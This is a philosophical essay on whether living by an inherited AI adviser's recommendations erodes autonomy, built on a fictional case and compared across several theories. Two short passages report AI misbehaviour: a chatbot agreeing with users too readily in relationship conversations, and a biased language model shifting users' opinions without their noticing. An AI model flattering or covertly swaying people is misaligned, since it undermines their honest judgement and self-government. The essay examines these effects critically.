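# Whether living by the advice of an inherited AI erodes individual autonomy

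## The case of an inherited adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends beliefs or actions to a person but has no power to carry them out or to penalise her if she refuses. An inherited adviser is an AI adviser whose aims and principles come from people of an earlier generation than its users. No inherited adviser exists yet, since chatbots that give personal advice are only a few years old and the companies that make them are still changing them. But philosophers and AI researchers already argue about how steady advice from a machine affects a person's autonomy, which means directing her life by her own judgement and values. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy in similar terms, as a capacity for self-rule. Theories of autonomy differ on what makes a value a person's own, but an inherited adviser is a hard case for all of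 them because it never compels anyone and could govern people only through their habits and trust.

### Ines and her town

Ines is a fictional 24-year-old in a fictional town. Her great-grandparents' generation built an AI adviser, and the town has used it ever since for questions about schooling, work, housing and marriage. Nobody has to consult it, but nearly everyone does, mostly because their parents did. Official forms open with the adviser's suggestion already filled in, and anyone can replace it without paying a fee or giving a reason. Ines had thought of leaving to study music. When she opens the form young people use to register for training, she finds "nursing, district hospital" in the box and, below it, a link to the adviser's reasons.

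In each of four variants she ends up training as a nurse.

- **A.** She opens the reasons (steady work, a shortage of nurses, parents who are getting older), sets them against what she wants from music, and comes to agree.
- **B.** She submits the form with the reasons unread.
- **C.** She has followed the adviser since childhood and can no longer decide without it. If the service went down for a month, the form would sit on her desk for a month.
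- **D.** Nobody alive can revise the adviser. The people who knew how to change its principles are dead, and they left no procedure for doing it.

Variant D is a fact about the town rather than about Ines, so it can hold together with any of the others.

Reliance, the share of a person's choices that follow the adviser's recommendation, is the same in A and B. In B, Ines also shows deference, which means she adopts a choice because the adviser recommends it, without assessing the reasons herself. In C, she can no longer stop deferring at will. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI systems, calls the process that could lead to C "substitution". Through addictive design and long use, a system gradually takes over functions that belonged to the user, until she stops formulating her own reasons, tolerating indecision and consulting people who might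 disagree with her. Because she may be entirely satisfied with this, the framework does not count her surface consent as evidence of autonomy.

The worry about autonomy concerns who made the decision, so it remains even if the advice is good. Nothing in the case implies that nursing is the wrong choice for Ines, who might be a mediocre musician and a very good nurse.

### Counsel without coercion

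The simplest way for one party to govern another is to force her, so it matters whether the adviser does that. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and separates it from persuasion and manipulation. Most of the modern discussion goes back to an essay of 1969, also called "Coercion", in which the American philosopher Robert Nozick analysed choice under threat. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

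1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A;
2. P communicates a claim to Q;
3. according to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about some consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it;
4. Q finds the claim credible;
5. Q does not do A;
6. part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

Let A be leaving town to study music. Even if one grants that a machine can aim at things, the third condition fails, because the adviser will not do anything to Ines if she leaves. It may forecast that she will earn little and miss her parents, but these are warnings rather than threats. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout on Nozick's essay, illustrates the difference with an employer whose staff are about to vote on joining a union. An employer who would rather stay in business, but commits to closing if the union wins in order to deter the vote, makes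 a threat. An employer who would prefer to close if the union won, and says so only to inform the staff, gives a warning. The disputed case is an employer who would in fact close if the union won, and truthfully says so, but does so to deter the vote.

An inherited adviser could come close to that disputed case. Suppose the builders wanted young people to stay, and designed the adviser to show forecasts of low pay to anyone who thought of leaving. They would have chosen the message to influence them, but would not have arranged the low pay. Nozick discusses a similar case, in which a teacher warns a lazy student that he will fail. The teacher wants to change the student's behaviour, but Nozick sees no threat because the teacher does not decide to fail him in order to make laziness less attractive. I think the forecasts would not be threats either, provided they are true; false ones would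 raise a question of deception.

A threat makes someone worse off than she would otherwise be, so identifying one requires a baseline. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes one day to spare him if he does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. Nozick uses the baseline the slave himself prefers, the moral one, and so counts the proposal as a threat. The example matters for any old institution because long practice shapes what people regard as usual. Suppose Ines's town had for three generations delayed the papers of anyone who rejected the adviser's suggestion. A clerk who promised her no delay if she chose nursing would be doing her a favour by local custom, but threatening her by the moral baseline. The case depends on the fact that her town has no such delay, because otherwise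 the customs around the adviser could coerce her even though the adviser itself threatened nobody.

Some writers define coercion more broadly. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), set "the moral coercion of public opinion" beside legal penalties and complained of the despotism of custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a narrower sense that excludes mere disapproval and emotional manipulation. Kiener reports more recent attempts to broaden the term, including an argument that mirrors inside shopping carts, which researchers installed to make shoppers conscious of their weight, could coerce obese people through shame. If Ines's neighbours would shun her for leaving, Mill would have grounds to call that coercion, but it would come from the neighbours rather than the adviser. For this reason, the neighbours in the case are only surprised when someone leaves.

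The adviser gives what Hobbes called counsel. In *Leviathan*, his political treatise of 1651, Hobbes observes that the words "do this" can express either a command or counsel. Someone who commands expects obedience for no reason except his own will, and Hobbes infers that he seeks his own benefit. Someone who counsels gives reasons based on the hearer's benefit. On this account, a person can owe obedience to a command, for instance because she has covenanted to obey, but nobody can owe it to counsel, since the person who ignores counsel bears the harm herself. A covenant to follow the counsel would turn it into a command.

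By this test, the adviser only counsels, because its reasons concern Ines's own good and she has not promised to follow its advice. Her habit in variant C is not a promise, however reliably she follows it. If the town made its eighteen-year-olds swear to accept the adviser's suggestions, those suggestions would become commands, even with the same wording.

Hobbes's definition of counsel does little to exclude bad counsel. He wrote that a counsellor "pretendeth only (whatsoever he intendeth)" the good of the person he advises, where to pretend means to profess. An adviser whose builders mainly wanted to staff the hospital would still be counselling Ines, as long as it gave her reasons that appealed to her own benefit. Hobbes dealt with this separately, in his first condition for a good counsellor, which is that the counsellor's ends and interests not conflict with those of the person he advises.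 He also denied that anyone has a right to be another person's counsellor, and suspected those who demand such a right of wanting to know that person's plans or gain something for themselves. Ines did not ask for the counsel in the box on her form.

### The argument

The adviser neither coerces Ines nor commands her, so a critic has to show that she could lose some of her self-government in another way.

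1. A person governs herself only if her choices come from judgement and values of her own.
2. An adviser that is habitual, default and trusted settles many of her choices, although she may refuse.
3. The judgement and values that settle them are its builders', whom she neither chose nor can answer.
4. So living by its advice erodes her autonomy.

The conclusion follows only if "its builders'" in step 3 means "its builders' and not hers". Values, like Ines's love of music, can come from other people and still be one's own. In variant A she reads the builders' reasons and finds that she shares them, and it would be odd to say that her choice is no longer hers because her great-grandparents would have approved of it. A defender of the argument must therefore explain what makes an inherited value one's own and show that Ines has not met that standard in variant B or C.

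Step 2 depends on the word "settles". A critic will object that an adviser settles nothing while the user can delete its suggestion with one keystroke. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, replies that the user is free to ignore advice in any single exchange, but the danger builds up over the relationship. His example is driving directions. Someone asks an assistant for a route, finds it usually right and stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. Her goals have not changed, and she was always free to take a different turn.

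This supports step 2 best in variant C. It illustrates a mathematical model, which Oberman himself calls a caricature, and contains no data about actual people. The model also leaves out the possibility that a person may use advice to form a different plan of her own, which matters a great deal here. For example, a driver may infer from the recommended turn that there must be traffic ahead and take a third road. Ines in variant A is closer to that driver than to the one who has stopped checking, even though she accepts the recommendation in the end.

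The suggestion in the box is another route to influence. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on AI in government, compares chatbots that draft documents with the *piaoni* system of Ming China, under which senior officials drafted the emperor's replies for his approval. Whoever writes the draft frames the options, and the draft tends to become the decision because accepting it takes less effort than replacing it. The town's forms closely resemble this system, but an emperor had many papers to get through, while Ines has one career to choose and as long as she likes to think about it. The effect is probably stronger on the minor forms she fills in every month than on this one.

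Step 3 depends on how the adviser works. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes proposals for a moral adviser that would work out the implications of the user's own stated values, and for a "Socratic" one that would only prompt her to think harder. Step 3 is much weaker against such designs, although somebody still has to decide how the machine gets from her values to a recommendation. This defence isn't available for an inherited adviser whose builders fixed its principles. Ines can sometimes change a teacher's or parent's mind by arguing with them, but she cannot change the minds of builders who died before she was born. Outside variant D, though, living people could revise the adviser if she persuaded them, and any principles they knowingly leave in place are partly theirs too.

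One objection to this whole line of reasoning is that people have always taken advice. Erler and Müller conclude that autonomy concerns seem to be the same for human and AI advisers. In their example, Theodore wants to invest his retirement savings without learning how to invest. He deserves no criticism for leaving most of those decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and spending his time on something he cares about more. But they argue that someone who systematically deferred to a machine on weighty ethical choices, and could only repeat its rationale when asked to justify them, would have failed to develop an important part of herself.

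A choice between music and nursing is not exactly a moral one, but it is closer to a moral choice than to Theodore's investments, because it decides what Ines will spend her time on. Parity between human and machine advisers is also less reassuring than it may seem, because it implies that a woman who had obeyed her aunt in everything since childhood would be in the same trouble as Ines in variant C. That sounds right, but the aunt could not advise the whole town through its official forms for three generations.

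### What exists now

The everyday uses in the case already have counterparts. Erler and Müller list voice assistants, diagnostic aids for doctors and automated financial advisers, all narrow systems. People now also ask general chatbots questions much like Ines's. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of the sampled conversations sought personal guidance, roughly a quarter of it about careers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants reported asking a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week. Neither group represents the general population, and people who ask for advice do not necessarily defer to it.

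Variant D has no counterpart among these systems. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that Claude agreed with users too readily in 25% of conversations about relationships. It wrote new training material to correct this, and in its tests the next model, Opus 4.7, did it half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. The company does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new material. But the people responsible for Claude were alive to notice the fault and try to correct it, which nobody could do in variant D.

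Today's adult users also learned to make decisions before chatbots existed, while Ines has had access to the adviser all her life. Studies of present users can therefore test parts of step 2, such as whether people accept suggestions without reading them, but they cannot show what happens to someone who grew up with an adviser. Even for present systems, Bengio and colleagues list the lack of long-term evidence as a main difficulty in judging how AI affects autonomy.

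## What autonomy is and what would count as losing it

Few philosophers would reject step 1 of the argument, but they disagree about what makes a person's judgement and values her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competency conditions, such as being able to reason and control oneself, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are her own. In variant C, Ines cannot decide without the adviser, so the obvious worry is her competence. In variant B, she could have weighed the reasons but did not bother, so a critic has to argue that her choice was not authentic.

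The same entry distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which is the ability to act on one's desires. Ines has that freedom, since nothing stops her from typing "music" in the box. Autonomy concerns whether the desires that move her are her own.

It also distinguishes basic from ideal autonomy, which limits what a critic can sensibly claim. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself. It protects adults from paternalism, and any plausible account must grant it to most of them. Ideal autonomy requires freedom from all distorting influences, and may belong to nobody. A critic who said that everyone in Ines's town lacked basic autonomy would remove the usual objection to somebody taking charge of them, which he presumably doesn't want to do. He would do better to claim a smaller loss, or one that affects only people like Ines in variant C.

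### Endorsing one's own motives

People have desires about their own desires, and Frankfurt (1971) built an influential theory on this fact in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Wanting to smoke is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that desire is a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her "will". If she wants a particular first-order desire to be her will, she has a "second-order volition". A creature without second-order volitions is a "wanton". It may reason cleverly about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act. Frankfurt was writing about free will, and later extended the theory to autonomy.

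Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving and fights it, and when he gives in he can truly say that a force other than his own moved him. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about his craving. The third is delighted with his addiction and would restore it if it faded. Frankfurt argues that this willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would win no matter what he wanted, but that he still takes the drug freely, because this is the will he wants to have.

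Ines in variant C could resemble any of these men. If she is ashamed of her dependence and wishes she could fill in a form by herself, she is like the unwilling addict. If she has never formed a view about it, she is a wanton in this part of her life, and Frankfurt allows that adults can act wantonly some of the time. If she loves living this way, she follows the adviser freely even though she could not do otherwise. So under his theory, whether she is autonomous depends on how she regards her dependence, and the contented Ines, who worries critics most, has the strongest claim to autonomy.

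Variant B is easier for Ines to pass than one might expect, because Frankfurt does not require deliberation. He thinks some people are kind because they want to be kind, without forethought, and that a person can form even second-order volitions capriciously. If Ines is happy to be someone who goes along with the adviser, not reading the reasons does not count against her.

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, similarly held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the process by which she comes to identify with them meets certain constraints. In his 1988 book, he instead defined autonomy as a "second-order capacity of persons to reflect critically upon their first-order preferences", and to accept those preferences or try to change them. The choices must also have what he called procedural independence, meaning that coercion,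 manipulation and the like have not produced them. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, treats the 1988 book as the classic statement.

Requiring the ability to reflect, rather than identification, makes it easier to count Ines as autonomous in variant B, since she had that ability but didn't use it. In variant C, the answer depends on how much she is unable to do. Someone who cannot choose a career unaided might still be able to ask whether she wants to live like that, and to try to change. By Dworkin's definition, trying would be enough, even if she failed.

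Both theories face a regress. If Ines's desire to follow the adviser is hers only because she endorses it, something must make the endorsement hers, and a third-order endorsement would need a fourth-order one, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so a man who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly insist that no further question arises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to "satisfaction", meaning the absence of restlessness or resistance toward one's motives.

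That does stop the regress, but it stops at an attitude that upbringing alone may have produced. A young woman who has never met anyone who lived without the adviser will probably feel little restlessness about it. Her calm is weak evidence that the motive is her own, because she would feel the same calm if her great-grandparents had deliberately instilled it.

One objection to theories like Frankfurt's concerns implanted endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that these theories treat the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes as irrelevant, so she could be brainwashed into endorsing her motives and still be autonomous. Frankfurt anticipated something similar in a footnote, where he imagines that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He concludes that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just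 as two people who flick different switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on one light.

If the builders designed the adviser so that their descendants would love obeying it, then on Frankfurt's view Ines and the builders could both be fully responsible for her becoming a nurse. This account of responsibility is coherent, but a critic who wanted to know who governs Ines will feel that Frankfurt concedes most of the critic's point in the footnote.

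### How the motive arose

One remedy is to make the history of a motive part of the test. According to Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, Frankfurt responds to the regress by relying on the structure of a person's attitudes at the time, while Dworkin and the American philosopher John Christman rely on the procedure by which she arrived at them. On Christman's view, roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not disavow it on learning where it came from. She must also accept it under conditions that do not "effectively prevent reflection altogether" (Christman 2020, *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*).

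To apply this test, someone would have to tell Ines that her great-grandparents' generation chose the adviser's principles, that they valued steady work and wanted young people to stay near their parents, and that her own wish to be a nurse began when she saw the word in a box. The wish is hers if she shrugs and still wants to be a nurse, but not if she feels that someone has used her.

In variant A she would probably not object, because she already has her own reasons for the choice, although she may not have known all of the builders' aims. In variant B it is unclear whether she would object. Two young women could submit the same form, leaving the same reasons unread, and only one would be autonomous, because they would react differently to a conversation that never takes place. This is less strange if the question is whose desire it is rather than how carefully she chose. The requirement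 about reflection matters most in variant C, because if Ines can consider whether to object to the adviser only by consulting it, her lack of objection is no evidence that she is autonomous.

The main difficulty is that a person's history shapes how she judges her desires as well as the desires themselves. Ines grew up with the adviser, so when she hears the story, she may be judging the desire's origin by standards that also came from the adviser. *Personal Autonomy* raises the more general problem that it is very hard to separate reasoning that confers autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without already assuming what autonomy is.

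Christman can answer that everyone's judgment is shaped by their history, and that his test excludes only histories that disable reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of indoctrination that leaves a person unable to question her own attitudes, so that her "programmers" govern her. Ines's town does not fit this example in variants A and B. She has heard of music schools, she can read the reasons, and her neighbours would only be surprised if she left. Most people's parents have shaped them at least as deeply, so a historical theory that implied she lacked autonomy in variant A would have to imply the same of nearly everyone.

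### What a person needs around her

The theories so far mainly concern a person's own attitudes and how she came to hold them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrated the second with two invented cases. A man trapped for life in a pit has enough food but can decide only things like when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her can think only about staying alive. Both make choices, but neither has much chance to shape their own life.

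One may object that this confuses autonomy with good fortune, since a prisoner can keep a mind of his own. Raz replies that his concern is with people who partly shape their own lives, and a prisoner with only trivial choices left can shape little of his.

Ines meets Raz's conditions in variants A and B, assuming the adviser does not manipulate her. In variant C she lacks the mental abilities. But the condition about options depends on more than her own state of mind. If nearly everyone in the town has accepted the adviser's suggestions for three generations, and it has rarely suggested music, the last music teacher may have moved away. The form would still accept "music" as an answer. Ines could then read every reason with great care, as in variant A, and still have fewer real options because of how other people used the adviser.

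Some philosophers go further and hold that a person cannot be autonomous in certain relationships, whatever she thinks of them. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Marina Oshana discusses a woman who, out of religious conviction, accepts a life under the Taliban in which others decide almost everything for her. Although the woman has reflected and is content, Oshana holds that she is not autonomous, because she no longer controls how she lives.

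The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual complaint that if a person can choose such a life freely and rationally and still not count as autonomous, the concept applies only to ways of life that a particular theorist approves of. It also reports the reply that a purely neutral account could not explain why people care about autonomy, and that a modest version of the stricter view would be compatible with liberalism if reasonable people could accept its values.

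Ines is not obviously subservient to anyone, so Oshana has little reason to deny that she is autonomous in variants A and B. Oshana probably would deny it in variant C, because if Ines's life comes to a halt when the service stops, she has lost practical control of her life, even though nobody else has taken control of it.

Catriona Mackenzie proposes that autonomy has three dimensions, each of which a person can have to a different degree. Self-determination means having the freedom and opportunity to make important choices. Self-governance means having the skills to make choices that express one's own values. Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to make such choices and to answer for them. In variant C, Ines keeps her self-determination but has lost much of her self-governance.

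Mackenzie's scheme is most useful in variant B because it raises the question of why Ines left the reasons unread. She may have been busy, or she may have felt that a 24-year-old had no business second-guessing something her whole family trusted. In the second case she has lost some self-authorisation, which Frankfurt's theory would not count as a loss of autonomy so long as she was at peace with her modesty. One objection is that Mackenzie's scheme makes self-confidence part of autonomy and so treats humble people as less autonomous. Mackenzie could reply that a humble person may doubt her answers without doubting that the question is hers to decide.

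Relational theories of this kind allow for help. In the 2025 revision of his notes, Christman mentions Joel Anderson's idea that autonomy needs "scaffolding", which can include technology as well as other people. In variant A, the adviser arguably provides such scaffolding, because it tells Ines about the shortage of nurses and leaves her to decide what to make of it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an autonomous person must be able to recognise good reasons. Knutzen argues that theories without this requirement, including Frankfurt's and Christman's, cannot properly explain why we hold autonomous people responsible for what they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against the requirement with the example of Othello, whose murder of his wife would still have been his own act even if jealousy had made him unable to see the evidence of her innocence.

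In variant C, Ines fails the test however sensible her career turns out to be. Knutzen describes a capacity that belongs to the person, and here only the adviser responds to reasons. By following its advice, Ines may still make choices that respond to them very well. If the hospital needed fewer nurses, the adviser's suggestion would change, and so would her form.

### The willing deferrer

The hardest case for a critic is someone who defers on purpose. Suppose Ines's neighbour Rosa, who is forty, has studied the adviser's principles and learned who chose them and why. She has also compared ten years of her own decisions with what it would have recommended, and found that hers were worse. After thinking about it all winter, she resolves to do whatever it recommends, in everything. Nobody has pressed her, and she can stop whenever she likes.

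Day to day, Rosa behaves exactly like Ines in variant B and submits her forms without reading the reasons. But each form follows from a decision she made herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person cannot form an intention without treating her own judgement as authoritative, even if it is only the judgement that she should follow someone else's advice. On this view, Rosa could not hand over that authority if she tried. But the entry also warns that a person's authority over her own actions can be empty, just as a political leader can hold office without having any real power.

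A monk under a vow of obedience makes a good comparison because few people think monks are brainwashed. Under the *Rule of Saint Benedict*, a sixth-century code for monasteries, a novice hears the whole Rule three times over a year and is free to leave during that time. After he takes the vow, he may no longer leave, and his superior can give him orders and discipline him. In Catholic teaching, however, the vow does not oblige him to obey an order to sin.

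Both count as autonomous on Frankfurt's theory, because the monk wants to be moved by his desire to obey, and Rosa by her desire to follow the adviser. Frankfurt held that a person can want a desire to be her will only if she already has that desire. But in a footnote he considers a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, even though he does not know what that is and may not have the same desire himself. Frankfurt called the case non-standard and did not pursue it.

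The footnote describes Rosa fairly well. She has endorsed a general desire to do what the adviser recommends, but she may have had no wish to sell her house until it recommended the sale. If endorsing the general desire is enough, selling the house is her own act, though it may not be if she must endorse each particular desire. The first reading is more plausible, since people often adopt policies without foreseeing every result, but it allows one endorsement to cover many later decisions.

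Dworkin and Christman should also count both people as autonomous, because both reflected, nobody manipulated them, and they know where their motives came from. Reath (1998) observes in the Routledge Encyclopedia entry *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that autonomy is compatible with taking on binding obligations after critical reflection. Walsh (2023) defends even submission in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, provided that it shows enough competence and authorisation "at its inception and / or its continuation".

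That "and / or" allows two readings. If competence at the start is sufficient, Rosa's winter of thought makes her autonomous for life, even if by fifty she is as unable to decide anything as Ines in variant C. If she must also remain competent, she is autonomous only as long as she could still change her mind. The second reading fits Dworkin better, because he defined autonomy as a capacity and Rosa may lose hers. It makes the monk's autonomy more doubtful, because although he may still be able to reconsider, he has promised not to act on it.

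On Oshana's theory, autonomy depends on who controls a person's life. The monk is not autonomous, however freely he took the vow, because his superior has real power over his daily life. Rosa has no superior, and nothing happens to her if she ignores the adviser. So, perhaps unexpectedly, she should count as more autonomous than the monk, at least while she is still able to stop following its advice. If living as though she had a master were enough to make her non-autonomous, the same would be true of anyone who strictly followed a diet.

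Rosa has the abilities, options and independence that Raz requires for autonomy. It is less clear whether she is the author of her life if she has made only one decision in it herself. For Mackenzie, it would matter why Rosa defers. If she thinks the adviser is better informed, she can still regard her decisions as hers to make. But if she has come to believe that her own wishes don't deserve consideration, she has lost self-authorisation, which a monk could lose in the same way.

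Knutzen also mentions Andrea Westlund's approach, in which the test is whether a person is prepared to answer for herself when others ask for her reasons. Rosa does well if someone asks why she follows the adviser, because she can describe its record and her own, but she does badly if someone asks why she is selling the house, because she can say only that the adviser told her to. Erler and Müller's worry about people who can only repeat a machine's rationale applies only to the question about the house.

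Because the monk's vow has a limit, he has to keep judging whether an order is sinful. Most of these theories leave out this advantage over Rosa, who resolved to follow the adviser in everything and so has no occasion to judge its recommendations, even to notice that it has gone wrong. If she had made an exception for anything cruel or plainly mad, she would have to keep using some of her judgement, and her deference would look much more like the ordinary trust people place in a good doctor.

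Rosa's case means that a critic cannot read step 1 as requiring a fresh judgement behind every choice. On that reading, Rosa would fail step 1 from the first day, and so would the monk and Theodore, who lets an adviser manage his retirement savings. If step 1 allows a person to use their judgement by deciding whom to defer to, Rosa satisfies it for as long as she could revise her decision. In variants B and C, Ines never made such a decision, because she began deferring before she was old enough to consider it. A critic therefore has a better case against her deference than against Rosa's.

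### A whole life and a single domain

A person can be autonomous in general but not in one part of her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who run their own lives but may be unable to control their smoking. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies this idea to people, such as doctors and financial professionals, who use current AI systems to help them make decisions. It divides autonomy within a domain into skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in that domain, and authentic value formation, which is the ability to form values and preferences about it that are genuinely one's own.

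Their argument about competence starts by comparing AI systems with other tools that can fail. A person can see or feel that a shovel is damaged, and radiologists learn the signs of a faulty scan. AI systems usually give no such signs, so the user cannot tell when to rely on the output and loses track of whether her decisions serve her own aims. This can happen the first time she uses a system, before she has lost any skill through disuse.

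Mistakes are particularly hard to detect in career choices. A wrong diagnosis often comes to light within weeks, but if nursing is wrong for Ines, she may realise it after fifteen years or never, and she can't compare it with the life in music she didn't have. Reading the reasons, as she does in variant A, only partly protects her, because she can't independently check the forecasts behind them.

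Buijsman and colleagues propose, as a minimal condition, that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she is able, in principle, to become aware of it. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits the commitments that make her who she is. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a language model that was biased for or against it. Participants tended to adopt the model's bias, both in their writing and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it did not. This suggests that people can adopt a system's bias without knowing it, though it was a single experiment on one topic, and a change of opinion about social media is much smaller than a change in what someone wants from life.

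The condition works less well for Ines because it assumes that a person had values before the system influenced them. There may never have been a shift for her to notice, because the values she would use to judge one formed under the same influence. So she might pass the test only because she has no earlier values to compare her current ones with. Her love of music is the best evidence against this, since the adviser did not suggest it.

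Buijsman and colleagues do not regard every loss of autonomy as a problem. A programmer who can no longer write code without an assistant may be better off if she produces better code with it than she used to without it. She loses autonomy in one task but gains some in pursuing her larger goals. The same reasoning applies to Theodore and to most of the minor forms Ines fills in every month.

It does not easily cover Ines's choice of career. The exchange makes sense only if a person has goals of her own for the delegated task to serve, and people form such goals partly by deciding what work to do. Relying on the adviser for tax forms and housing applications would give Ines more time for music, but if she relies on it to decide whether music matters, it is hard to name the larger goal she has advanced. Rosa's policy of following the adviser in everything has the same weakness, although she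 chose the policy for a reason of her own.

### The verdicts side by side

Variant D, in which nobody alive can revise the adviser, changes few of the results. On most of these theories, Ines's autonomy depends on her motives, abilities and options, which can be the same whether or not the town has kept a procedure for changing the principles. D could matter indirectly, because learning about it might lead her to disown a motive, or because an adviser with outdated principles might slowly narrow the options the town offers. But a critic who thinks D is wrong in itself will probably have to appeal to something other than Ines's autonomy, such as the power the builders still have over people who cannot answer them.

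The verdicts in the table are inferences from each theory, not claims these philosophers have made about inherited advisers. "Yes" means that Ines or Rosa is autonomous in the choice.

| Theory | A: weighs the reasons and agrees | B: leaves the reasons unread | C: cannot decide without it | D: nobody can revise it | Rosa: defers by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she endorses the motive that moves her | Yes | Yes, if she is content to be moved this way | Only if she endorses her dependence | No change | Yes, if endorsing a general policy is enough |
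| Dworkin: she can reflect on her motives, free of manipulation | Yes | Yes | Only if she can still question her dependence and try to change it | No change | Yes, while the capacity lasts |
| Christman: she would not reject the motive on learning its history | Very probably | Depends on how she would react | No, if she cannot reflect without the adviser | Matters if learning of it would change her reaction | Yes |
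| Raz: abilities, options and independence | Yes, if music is still a real option | Same as A | No, she lacks the abilities | Matters if her options shrink | Probably |
| Oshana: she has practical control of her life | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, while she can stop; the monk is not |
| Mackenzie: self-determination, self-governance, self-authorisation | Yes, in all three | Depends on whether she feels entitled to decide | Self-governance largely lost | No direct change | Depends on why she defers |
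| Knutzen: she can recognise and respond to reasons | Yes | Yes, though she does not use the ability | No | No change | Yes, while she could still recognise bad advice |
| Buijsman and colleagues: competence and value formation in the domain | Mostly, but she cannot check the forecasts | Doubtful, if her values have shifted unnoticed | No | Makes unnoticed shifts harder to correct | At first, less so if her skill fades |

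## When it is reasonable to follow another's judgement

Most theories of autonomy allow Rosa to defer to the adviser, because she decided to do so after studying its record. Some philosophers still object to deference itself, whatever led to it. Their opponents answer that someone who refuses to follow a more reliable judge just makes more mistakes.

### Advice and obedience

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff took one of the strictest views in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He argued that people have a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which means working out for themselves what they ought to do. He concluded that an autonomous man may do what another person tells him, "but not because he has been told to do it" (quoted in an essay on Wolff at MIT OpenCourseWare). Pomona College's *Main points*, a page of notes for students, gives the example of a driver who should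 stop at a stop sign because driving on is dangerous, not because the state said so.

Wolff was attacking the state, which claims a right to obedience. Nobody claims that right for the adviser, but Wolff's standard for learning from other people still applies to Ines. He allowed that a person can learn about his moral obligations from others, but only as a mathematician learns from colleagues, by following an argument until he sees for himself that it is valid, and not as people learn from an explorer, by believing reports of places they cannot see. Ines learns as the mathematician does in variant A, but in variant B she takes the adviser's word as people take an explorer's. Vallicella observes in *Notes on Anarchism II* that it seems to follow from Wolff's view that a responsible person must disregard any moral instruction he cannot validate for himself.

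A patient who puts herself in a doctor's hands gives up some autonomy over her treatment, but Wolff thought this was obviously reasonable in at least some cases. So on his view, deference can be sensible even though it reduces a person's autonomy. He could agree that Theodore invests his savings well but deny that Theodore invests them autonomously.

How much autonomy a person loses by following another's judgement depends on what she has to see for herself. Wolff describes a passenger on a sinking ship who does what the captain says because disobeying would cause dangerous confusion at the lifeboats. The passenger is not obeying, in Wolff's sense, because he would do the same if everyone were following another passenger instead. Rosa can similarly say that she is not obeying her adviser, since she would follow any other source with the same record.

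Rosa passes Wolff's test if she needs only a good reason for following the adviser, but fails it if she needs to see the reason for each action. The stricter requirement could not also apply to facts, because people would then know very little. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (2020) argues that on many scientific questions non-specialists meet their intellectual duties almost entirely by deferring. Even in variant A, Ines has to take the shortage of nurses on trust.

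### Authority as a service

Raz thought that authority and reason could be compatible. On his "service conception", an authority serves people by helping them act on reasons they already have. Under his normal justification thesis, A has authority over B if B would conform better to the reasons that apply to her by trying to follow A's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. His pre-emption thesis holds that B should then let A's directive replace her own weighing of those reasons, rather than adding it to them as one more reason.

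Raz's standard example is an arbitrator. Two people who take a quarrel to him expect his ruling to settle it. If they weighed the ruling alongside their old arguments, they would still have to settle the quarrel themselves. They would also count some arguments twice, since the ruling already reflects them. Ines would make the same mistake if she counted the adviser's suggestion of nursing as one reason and the shortage of nurses as another, since the shortage is part of why the adviser suggested nursing.

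The adviser issues no directives, but Raz thought pre-emption applied to experts as well as rulers. He also thought authority depended on the person and the subject. An expert pharmacologist may have no reason to accept the government's judgement about the safety of drugs, though her neighbours do. By the same reasoning, the adviser could have authority over Ines's tax return but not over her cello playing.

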